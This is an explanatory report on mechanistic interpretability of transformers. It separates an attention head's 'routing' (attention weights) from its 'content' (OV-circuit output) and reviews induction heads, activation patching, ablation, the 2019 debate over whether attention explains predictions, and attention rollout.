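# Routing and Content in Mechanistic Explanations of Transformers

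## How attention moves information through a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Almost all large language models build on this design, which dates from 2017. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such predictions by the computations inside the network. Much of it concerns attention, the operation that lets the computation at one word draw on earlier words. Small components called attention heads carry out this operation. Each head selects which earlier words to draw on and determines what to carry over from them. Researchers often name particular heads as responsible when they explain why a model flattered a user or repeated a falsehood, but it is not always clear whether their explanation is about which words a head selects or what it carries over.

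### From text to prediction

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most readers would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form to work out how the model does this.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The sentence about Mary has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Rarer words are split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a language model, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token has a numbered position. The model looks up a vector for each token,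 a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and adds another vector that encodes the position.

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every component of the model adds its output. There is one vector per position, so fourteen here. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, each vector is its starting value plus everything that earlier components have added to it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix of learned numbers, and "writes" to it by adding a result back. Training fixes the matrices, which are then the same for every text, while the vectors, or activations, change with the text.

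GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer contains twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP can therefore transform information already at a position, but only attention heads can move information between positions. The name "Mary" is at position 2 and the prediction forms at position 14, so at least one head has to move information about the name to a later position.

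After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ is its probability, and $u$ runs over the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter, and researchers often report the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Over 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the other one. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name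 the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences and gave it an average probability of 49%.

### Inside one attention head

This example follows a single head in one of the later layers as it computes its output for the final "to". The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head, and $i$ is the position that receives the output, here 14.

The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. A restriction called the causal mask prevents the head from using later positions. Queries and keys are short vectors, with 64 numbers each in GPT-2 small.

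Next comes a score for each position, the dot product of the query with that position's key. To take a dot product, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point in similar directions. The head divides each score by the square root of the key's length $d_h$ (here 8, the root of 64), which keeps the scores in a workable range, and then applies softmax across positions:

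$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The values $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and together they form the attention pattern. In the denominator, $m$ runs over every position the head can read. The weights for one receiving position sum to one, so a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others. Suppose the head could read only "Mary", the first "John" and "store", with invented scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the score for "John" rose to 3, the weight on "Mary" would fall to 0.49 even though its own score stayed the same. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found a few late heads that they named "name mover heads". From the final position, these heads gave the correct name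 an average weight of 0.59.

So far the head has moved nothing. For that it computes a value vector at each position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, adds the value vectors together in proportion to their weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. In one line:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The head output $h_i$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Each term in the sum multiplies the attention weight $A_{ij}$, a single number, by the vector $W_O W_V x_j$, which is what the head would add if it gave position $j$ its full attention. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that which positions a head reads is separable from what it takes from them, and that different matrices govern the two (the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit"). By the later layers, $x_j$ includes whatever earlier heads and MLPs have added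 at position $j$ as well as the word itself, so the same word in the same place can yield different vectors in different texts.

All twelve heads in a layer do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each adds its output to the stream separately.

Newer models have kept the basic design but modified it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven open-weight models (models whose learned numbers anyone can download) that were high-performing as of September 2026. All eleven still retrieve from individual earlier tokens, but most combine different mechanisms. In Kimi K3, for example, three out of four layers combine earlier tokens into a running state that keeps no separate entry for each one. Those layers have no attention pattern over tokens to inspect, so an explanation in terms of heads and positions can cover only the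 remaining quarter.

### Presence, contribution and causal effect

Researchers connect a component with a behaviour by reading its activations, calculating its contribution to the output, or changing it and observing the effect. These methods support different claims.

Reading usually means training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. One could save the residual stream at the final "to" for thousands of sentences, label each by whether the first or the second name is the right answer, and train the classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the classifier can extract this information from the residual stream at that point. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of such results. A probe may have memorised its training examples, which researchers check by training it again on randomised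 labels and comparing the scores. A harder problem is that the model may not use what the probe finds. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property from models whose task did not require it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts refusals from a layer, which shows that refusal is decodable there but not that the layer computes it.

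Attribution divides an output among the components that produced it. The simplest form is direct logit attribution. The final residual vector is a sum of component outputs, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives each term as the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector. A normalisation step rescales the total just before the unembedding, so analysts hold the scale fixed. Subtracting a head's term for "John" from its term for "Mary" gives its direct contribution to the logit difference. This excludes the head's effects through later components, which can be large. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing early attention layers had large total effects on the output, although those layers contributed almost nothing directly.

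Measuring a component's causal effect requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output and reruns the rest of the model. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average as a baseline. They instead used the average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a head is writing some name but removes the information about which name it is.

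Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two prompts that differ in a single respect. The researcher saves the model's activations on one prompt, pastes one of them into a run on the other, and records how the output changes. For example, Lincroft and colleagues took the residual stream vector at "Tower", partway through the model, from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and pasted it into a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in. The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". What the test can detect depends on the choice of prompts. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching it with activations from an Italian translation of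 the same prompt locates the parts that deal with the language.

The direction of patching also matters. Pasting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while pasting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different answers. If a result needs two components together, damaging either one breaks it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the result, but damaging only one doesn't break it.

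Interventions can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. The usual interpretation is that these heads are backups that take over after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that many of the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated one in proportion to its signal, and that they counteract it less as the signal weakens. They gradually weakened the signal in four models judging true and false statements. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, with no sign of switching on abruptly. On either account, the drop after an ablation is smaller than the component's contribution.

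A measured effect also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) points out that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would survive a change in another. The paper tests this for only one connection in GPT-2 small, between the name mover heads and the earlier heads that steer them, and treats the result as exploratory. The effect changed little in that test, with changes to the earlier head altering the name mover's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size. More targeted variants such as path patching limit an intervention to a chosen route between components.

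All of these methods can be applied to a head's output, which already combines attention weights and vectors. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.8, and the vector from that position would add 5 to the logit for "Mary" at full attention. The head then adds 4 to the logit from that position. If it adds only 2 on another prompt, either the weight or the vector's effect on the logit may have halved, and the total alone doesn't distinguish the two.

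Two patches on the running sentence show the difference between changing where a head reads and changing what it reads there. The first replaces the name mover's output with its output from "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The two sentences first differ at the tenth token, and no position can draw on later ones, so the vectors at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are the same in both runs. If the head now copies "John", its attention weights must have shifted. The second patch uses the output from "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the head can give position 2 the same weight as before and still write a different name, because that position now holds "Alice". Either patch should lower the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", so a researcher who recorded only that drop would report in both cases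 that the head matters, without learning which kind of change caused it.

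## Routing and content defined

An attention head's output can change because the head reads from different positions or because the content at those positions changes. To distinguish these, a researcher has to write the output in a form that keeps position and content separate, then work out how much of the change is due to each.

### The QK and OV circuits

A head has four matrices, but they affect its output only in pairs. Putting the definitions of the query and the key into the formula for the score gives

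$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

where $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The query and key matrices matter only through their product $W_{QK}$, the QK circuit. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV circuit. In GPT-2 small both products are 768 by 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so a head can use at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream for each purpose. The two circuits can therefore draw on different parts of the same vector $x_j$.

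The head output then becomes

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad c_j = W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Routing is the set of attention weights $A_{ij}$, where $i$ is the receiving position and $j$ is the source. Content is the vector $c_j$ that the head contributes from position $j$ when the attention weight is 1. The weights depend on the receiving position and on every position the head can read, while the content depends only on the source. As Elhage and colleagues note, if a source has the same weight at two later positions, the head adds the same contribution from that source at both.

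They also propose a thought experiment that shows why the factorisation is useful. The model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern whatever the input. In the second run, each head is linear in its sources, so doubling $x_j$ doubles the contribution from position $j$, and contributions from different positions add. Neither holds in an ordinary run, because changing $x_j$ also changes the key at $j$ and therefore the attention weights. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

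The separability that Elhage and colleagues describe is a property of the formula. A researcher can calculate or alter either factor while holding the other fixed, but the two need not vary independently in practice. Both circuits read from the same residual stream, so most edits to a prompt will change the outputs of both.

In a one-layer model the separation extends to the weights. There $x_j$ is just the embedding of a token, so multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how much full attention to each source token raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 the table has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is an input that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that the head copies,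 because combinations of tokens then raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some source token lower its own logit.

In deeper models, routing is usually easier to inspect than content. An attention pattern is one number per pair of positions, which a researcher can plot, whereas content is a long vector whose individual entries have no obvious meaning. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) calls the pattern a readable "where" and the content an opaque "what", and observes that almost all work on interpreting attention has examined the pattern. To address this, Oskin trains models whose value entries, unlike those of ordinary models, must lie between 0 and 1, so that each can act as a detector for some feature. In models with 125 million parameters,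 44–62% of the entries became selective detectors.

In this report, "routing" on its own means the attention weights of a head, but the word has other uses. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for sending an intermediate result into a particular subspace of the residual stream, which counts as content here. Some researchers also use it for the learned process by which a detected concept leads to one kind of response rather than another. This broader process, which may involve many heads and MLPs, is called "policy routing" here.

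### Splitting a change in head output

Suppose a researcher runs the model on two prompts of the same length, so that positions line up, and a head's output at one receiving position differs between them. Write $A_j$ and $c_j$ for the weights and contents in the first run, and $A_j + \Delta A_j$ and $c_j + \Delta c_j$ for those in the second. The change in output is

$$\Delta h = \sum_j (A_j + \Delta A_j)(c_j + \Delta c_j) - \sum_j A_j c_j$$

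Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling $\sum_j A_j c_j$ leaves three sums:

$$\Delta h = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, c_j}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\, \Delta c_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta c_j}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The routing term is the change that the new weights would cause with the old contents. The content term is the change that the new contents would cause with the old weights. The interaction term is the rest of the change when the weights and contents both change. The equation is exact regardless of what caused the changes.

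Real contents are vectors, but taking their dot product with a chosen direction, such as the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John", turns each into a single number. The split into routing and content still holds, but the sizes of the two terms may depend on the direction. A head whose change is all routing for one pair of answers could have a large content term for another.

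Suppose an attention head reads two positions with contents +1 and −1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, the output falls to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The contents haven't changed, so the whole change of −1.4 is due to routing.

If the weights instead stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and both contents become −0.6, the output is again −0.6 and again changes by −1.4. This time the whole change comes from content: 0.9 × (−1.6) + 0.1 × 0.4 = −1.4. Any later component that receives only this head's output receives the same number in both cases. The rest of the model might still differ, because other heads can read whatever altered the contents from the residual stream at the source positions.

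The weights in each run sum to one, so the changes in weight sum to zero, and the routing term depends only on how the contents differ between positions. If every position holds the same content, as in the second case after the change, even a large shift in attention has no effect on the head's output.

The interaction term matters when a head starts to attend to a position that has itself changed. Suppose the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) while the contents go from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The four possible combinations give these outputs:

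| | Old contents (0, 0) | New contents (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| New weights (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Transplanting only the new attention weights into the old run (a pattern-only patch) has no effect. Transplanting only the new contents (a value-only patch) adds 1, and transplanting both adds 2. The extra unit can't be attributed to either change alone, because it arises only when the head puts more weight on a position whose content is no longer zero.

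Someone who ran only the pattern-only patch would conclude that routing was irrelevant here. Yet restoring the old weights in the new run would cut the output from 2 to 1, which makes routing look responsible for half of it. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because the interaction term counts towards routing in one direction and not in the other. One could avoid the asymmetry by giving half of the interaction to each side:

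$$\Delta h = \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \frac{c_j + c'_j}{2} + \sum_j \frac{A_j + A'_j}{2}\, \Delta c_j$$

where primes mark the second run. In the example this assigns 0.5 to routing and 1.5 to content. But the equal split is a bookkeeping rule, and nothing in the model picks it out. Reporting the interaction separately at least shows how much of the result depends on such a rule.

### How one head's content becomes another head's routing

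The output that an earlier head writes into the vectors $x_j$ can enter a later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head reads from, while V-composition changes what it reads there.

The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. Induction heads continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head raises the logit of "sat".

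This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one. At the first "sat", it reads "cat" and writes information about "cat" into the residual stream there. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "cat" encodes "cat". Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" encodes that "cat" came before. Because the query and key match, the head gives "sat" a large attention weight, and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction.

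The same steps are visible in the score. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and suppose the previous-token head gives its full weight to the position before, so that it adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$ to the stream at $j$. Leaving aside what it wrote at the receiving position $i$, the induction head's score is proportional to

$$e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

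The first part compares the current token with the token at $j$. The second, which drives an induction head, compares it with the token before $j$. Here the OV matrix of one head belongs to the QK circuit of another. Olsson and colleagues write that information about the attended token is nearly irrelevant to an induction head's attention pattern but extremely important to its output. For example, the induction head attends to "sat" because "cat" comes before it, and then copies "sat".

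The information about "cat" stored at "sat" is therefore content for the previous-token head, and it determines routing for the induction head. "Routing" and "content" are roles that information plays at a given head, not two kinds of information. If the previous-token head wrote the wrong word, the induction head would attend to the wrong place. A researcher looking only at the induction head would then report a routing failure, even though the cause was a content failure one layer earlier.

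GPT-2 seems to have a second way of building induction heads, through the query. According to Olsson and colleagues, an earlier head at the second "cat" attends to the first "cat" and copies its position into the current residual stream. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to form its query, and so attends to the token that followed the first "cat". The position might seem to belong to routing, but the earlier head copies it as content before the induction head uses it to route.

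In V-composition, one head moves information from position A to position B, another moves the result from B to C, and the pair acts like a single "virtual" head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices, so it has its own routing and content. Elhage and colleagues note that Q- and K-composition can't be reduced in this way. In their two-layer model, the virtual heads had little effect on prediction, while K-composition with one previous-token head was prominent. They later found a software error in their measure of composition. The link to the previous-token head remained in the corrected figures, and others appeared, including one from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

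Several tests support this account of induction heads. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one last time. The eigenvalues of the heads' QK and OV circuits were also strongly positive, as one would expect if the QK circuit matches tokens and the OV circuit copies them. Olsson and colleagues trained small models in which each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's. This supplies part of what a previous-token head normally provides and leaves the values unchanged. Induction heads then formed at a different point in training, and the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text shifted with them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat,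 Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. They found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head.

In larger models, the usual evidence is coarser. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn from the prompt. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance-level prediction and made a model with 3 billion much worse, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for the task. But zeroing a head's output removes both its routing and its content, so the experiment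 alone can't confirm that the heads work by matching and copying. The evidence for that comes from studies that examined the two circuits separately.

### Complications in real models

The routing term is well defined for the whole pattern, but attributing it to a single position can mislead, because softmax weights sum to one and a change at one position shifts the others. Heads can also attend to a position without reading much from it. Elhage and colleagues observed that when nothing in the text matches, an induction head attends to the first token, where the value vector is small, and so writes almost nothing. Some designs drop the requirement that weights sum to one. In the *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026), each head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which lets its total attention fall close to zero. The three-term split still holds for such a head, but changes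 in weight no longer have to sum to zero. The head can then write less overall without attending to any new position, and the split counts this as routing.

Before a head reads a residual vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Ferrando and colleagues explain that, with the standard deviation held constant, these steps form a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be absorbed into the head's matrices. So a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear in its sources only if the normalisation scale is fixed too. When the scale varies, a component that writes a large, unrelated vector at a position can weaken the content a head takes from that position, even though the relevant information is still present.

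Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then contains $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends only on the distance between the two positions. Each distance therefore has its own QK matrix, instead of all distances sharing one. Rotary encoding doesn't change the OV circuit, so content still depends only on the source.

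If a model rotates its values as well as its queries and keys, the OV map becomes $W_O R_{j-i} W_V$, so the same source vector yields different content at different distances. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) note in *RoVE* that selecting a token and transforming it are then no longer independent. They trained GPT-2-style models this way and found that these models learned somewhat better from examples in the prompt than models with ordinary rotary encoding. With rotated values, one can still define content as what the head would write at full attention, and the three-term split still works at any one receiving position. But content now depends on the receiving position as well as the source, so Elhage and colleagues' observation that equal weights on a source give equal contributions no longer holds.

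DeepSeek-V4 has this property for a different reason. To save memory, it uses one stored vector as both key and value, and many of these vectors summarise a block of tokens. Because the keys carry a rotation, the values do too, and the model applies a reverse rotation to the output so that contributions depend on relative distance. Because the vector is shared, a researcher who changes only the value at some position creates a state that the model could never reach by itself. Such a patch can still measure the content term, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do on a real prompt.

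### The argument for separating the two

The argument for separating routing from content in an explanation starts from the premise that different causes can produce the same head output. The example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 proves that this is possible for any head that reads at least two positions, but it doesn't show how often it happens. If routing hardly changes across a study's prompts, a researcher who measures the head's output is in effect measuring content and loses nothing by not separating the two.

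The two explanations fit the original data equally well, but they predict different behaviour on new inputs. In the same example, suppose a new prompt raises the content at the first position by 1 and changes nothing else. If the head's earlier change was due to routing, its weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the output rises from −0.6 to −0.4. If the change was due to content, the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, and the output rises to 0.3, so the two predictions differ in sign.

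The factorisation can be used to predict errors that Elhage and colleagues found in real but very small models. A head in a one-layer model may help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". But content depends only on the source, so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in the weights. A researcher who knew only that the head helps with the two correct phrases would have no reason to expect them. In a larger model, other components might mask the errors, so the prediction is more certain for the head's output than for the model's text.

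The argument also assumes that different causes need different repairs. Forcing the weights back to 0.9 and 0.1 restores the original output of 0.8 if routing caused the fall. If content caused it, no choice of weights will help, because both positions hold −0.6. The repair then has to change the OV circuit or whatever wrote the bad content.

An engineer could restore the head's output to 0.8 in both cases by adding 1.4, without knowing the cause, but whether this works on other prompts depends on the cause. On the new prompt above, an undamaged head would output 1.7. With the correction, the head whose contents had shifted also outputs 1.7, but the head whose weights had shifted outputs only 1.0. A correction to the output can therefore be good enough on the prompts used to design it and fail on others. If no other prompts matter, the engineer doesn't need to know the cause.

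Measuring a head's output alone is therefore not enough to support some conclusions. It can show that a head contributes to a behaviour, but routing and content must be separated to show that the model gave the wrong answer because the head attended to the wrong passage, or that redirecting its attention would fix the problem. A shift in one head's attention may also result from altered content from another head, so an explanation that considers only the head whose attention shifted may identify the wrong place to intervene. For some heads, the choice of position itself conveys the information, so describing the content they move would not explain their role.

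## What attention weights show and what they leave out

Attention weights are the easiest part of a head's computation to display. People often explain a prediction by colouring each input word according to its weight and citing the darkest words as the reason. This heatmap shows routing but not content. In 2019 researchers argued over whether such heatmaps could still explain predictions, and later methods have tried to add some of the missing content.

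### The 2019 dispute

The dispute concerned models simpler than transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicts from the average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

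They compared the weights with two such measures: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a word's input, and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, average agreement was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for deletion. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradients rose to about 0.65.

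The second test kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model's attention was highest on "waste". A different set of weights put the most attention on "was" instead, yet the model's score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Many texts in every dataset had similar alternatives. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

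The second test measures the routing term from the previous section, which is zero when every position holds the same content. A recurrent network can spread the evidence for "negative" over the vectors of many words, so the vectors at "was" and "waste" may both contain it. Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder was mixing words in this way, and the better agreement for the word-by-word encoder is consistent with that. If they were right, the heatmaps correctly showed which positions the models attended to, but the choice of position had little effect on the prediction.

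Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second, in which Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights or ran an automated search for new ones. This was done separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that normally computes the weights. An average film review has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust to match a single score, and it is unsurprising that some combination works. As a harder test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first one's predictions on all texts while attending as differently as possible. This also worked, though the new patterns were less extreme. On film reviews, the two models' predictions differed by 0.014 on average, while their attention diverged by 0.405 out of a possible 0.693.

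They also checked whether the models needed attention. Giving every word equal weight barely affected a news classifier, whose F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with the adversarial model's weights. The original weights therefore picked out informative words in a way that the adversarial weights did not.

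In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found and confirm that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for an output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also advise caution in using attention for that purpose. But they point out that a plausible account can be useful without being the only one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants to rank input words by importance use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose.

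### Following weights through several layers

By the later layers of a transformer, each position contains information from many words, so a large attention weight on the position of "cabinets" does not necessarily mean that the head is using information about cabinets.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace weights back to the input. Both average the weights over all heads in a layer and then allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, the adjusted matrix is

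$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats each entry as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. It multiplies the proportions along each path and adds the products, which is the same as multiplying the matrices. For two layers, the rollout is $\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}$.

In a hypothetical example, a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb after "the key to the cabinets". The example uses only three positions: "key", "cabinets" and a final position where the prediction forms. In layer 1, "cabinets" has a weight of 0.9 on "key" and 0.1 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the final position has a weight of 0.2 on "key" and 0.8 on "cabinets". After the adjustment, "cabinets" has a weight of 0.45 on "key" and 0.55 on itself in layer 1, and the final position has a weight of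 0.1 on "key", 0.4 on "cabinets" and 0.5 on itself in layer 2. The rollout from the final position is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.28 to "key" and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 to "cabinets".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could pass from one end to the other. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "key", the direct path carries 0.1 and the path through "cabinets" carries 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.45, for a total flow of 0.5. For "cabinets", the flow is 0.4. The flows need not sum to one because the method computes each separately.

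| Input position | Weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| "cabinets" | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| final position | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The layer 2 weights suggest that the model relies on the wrong noun, but both corrected measures rank "key" above it. Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on this verb task with a six-layer model, comparing each method's scores with the effect of blanking out input words. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But on a sentiment model, no method's scores had a correlation with input gradients above 0.14.

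Like the "virtual heads" of the previous section, rollout multiplies attention patterns, but it omits the OV matrices, which virtual heads include, and the MLPs. So it counts a weight of 0.4 as transferring 40% of the information, however the head transforms it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as an approximation, not the actual evolution of the model's vectors. Rollout also gives the same result for every possible output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers, so it can't show why a model predicted one class rather than another.

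Attention rollout and attention flow both favour early tokens in models with a causal mask, because more positions can read those tokens. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) reports that flow requires too much computation to use on large language models. In its tests on a question-answering dataset, an adapted version of rollout located the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. Later methods such as ALTI and information-flow routes follow the vectors themselves.

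### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, put part of the content back within a single layer. They scored each source position by the length of the vector that the head actually adds from it:

$$\|A_{ij}\,c_j\| = A_{ij}\,\|c_j\|$$

Multiplying attention weight by content length gives 0.4 for a position with a weight of 0.8 and content of length 0.5, and 1.2 for a position with a weight of 0.2 and content of length 6. A heatmap of the weights alone would rank the first position higher.

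This resolved a puzzle about BERT, a 2018 transformer that processes text in both directions. Many of BERT's heads give very large weights to separators, the special tokens that mark boundaries between passages in its input. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to a separator when the other tokens contain nothing useful to it. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts and found that the separators' contents were short enough to cancel much of the weight, so the separators added very little to the heads' outputs. The rank correlation between weight and content length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

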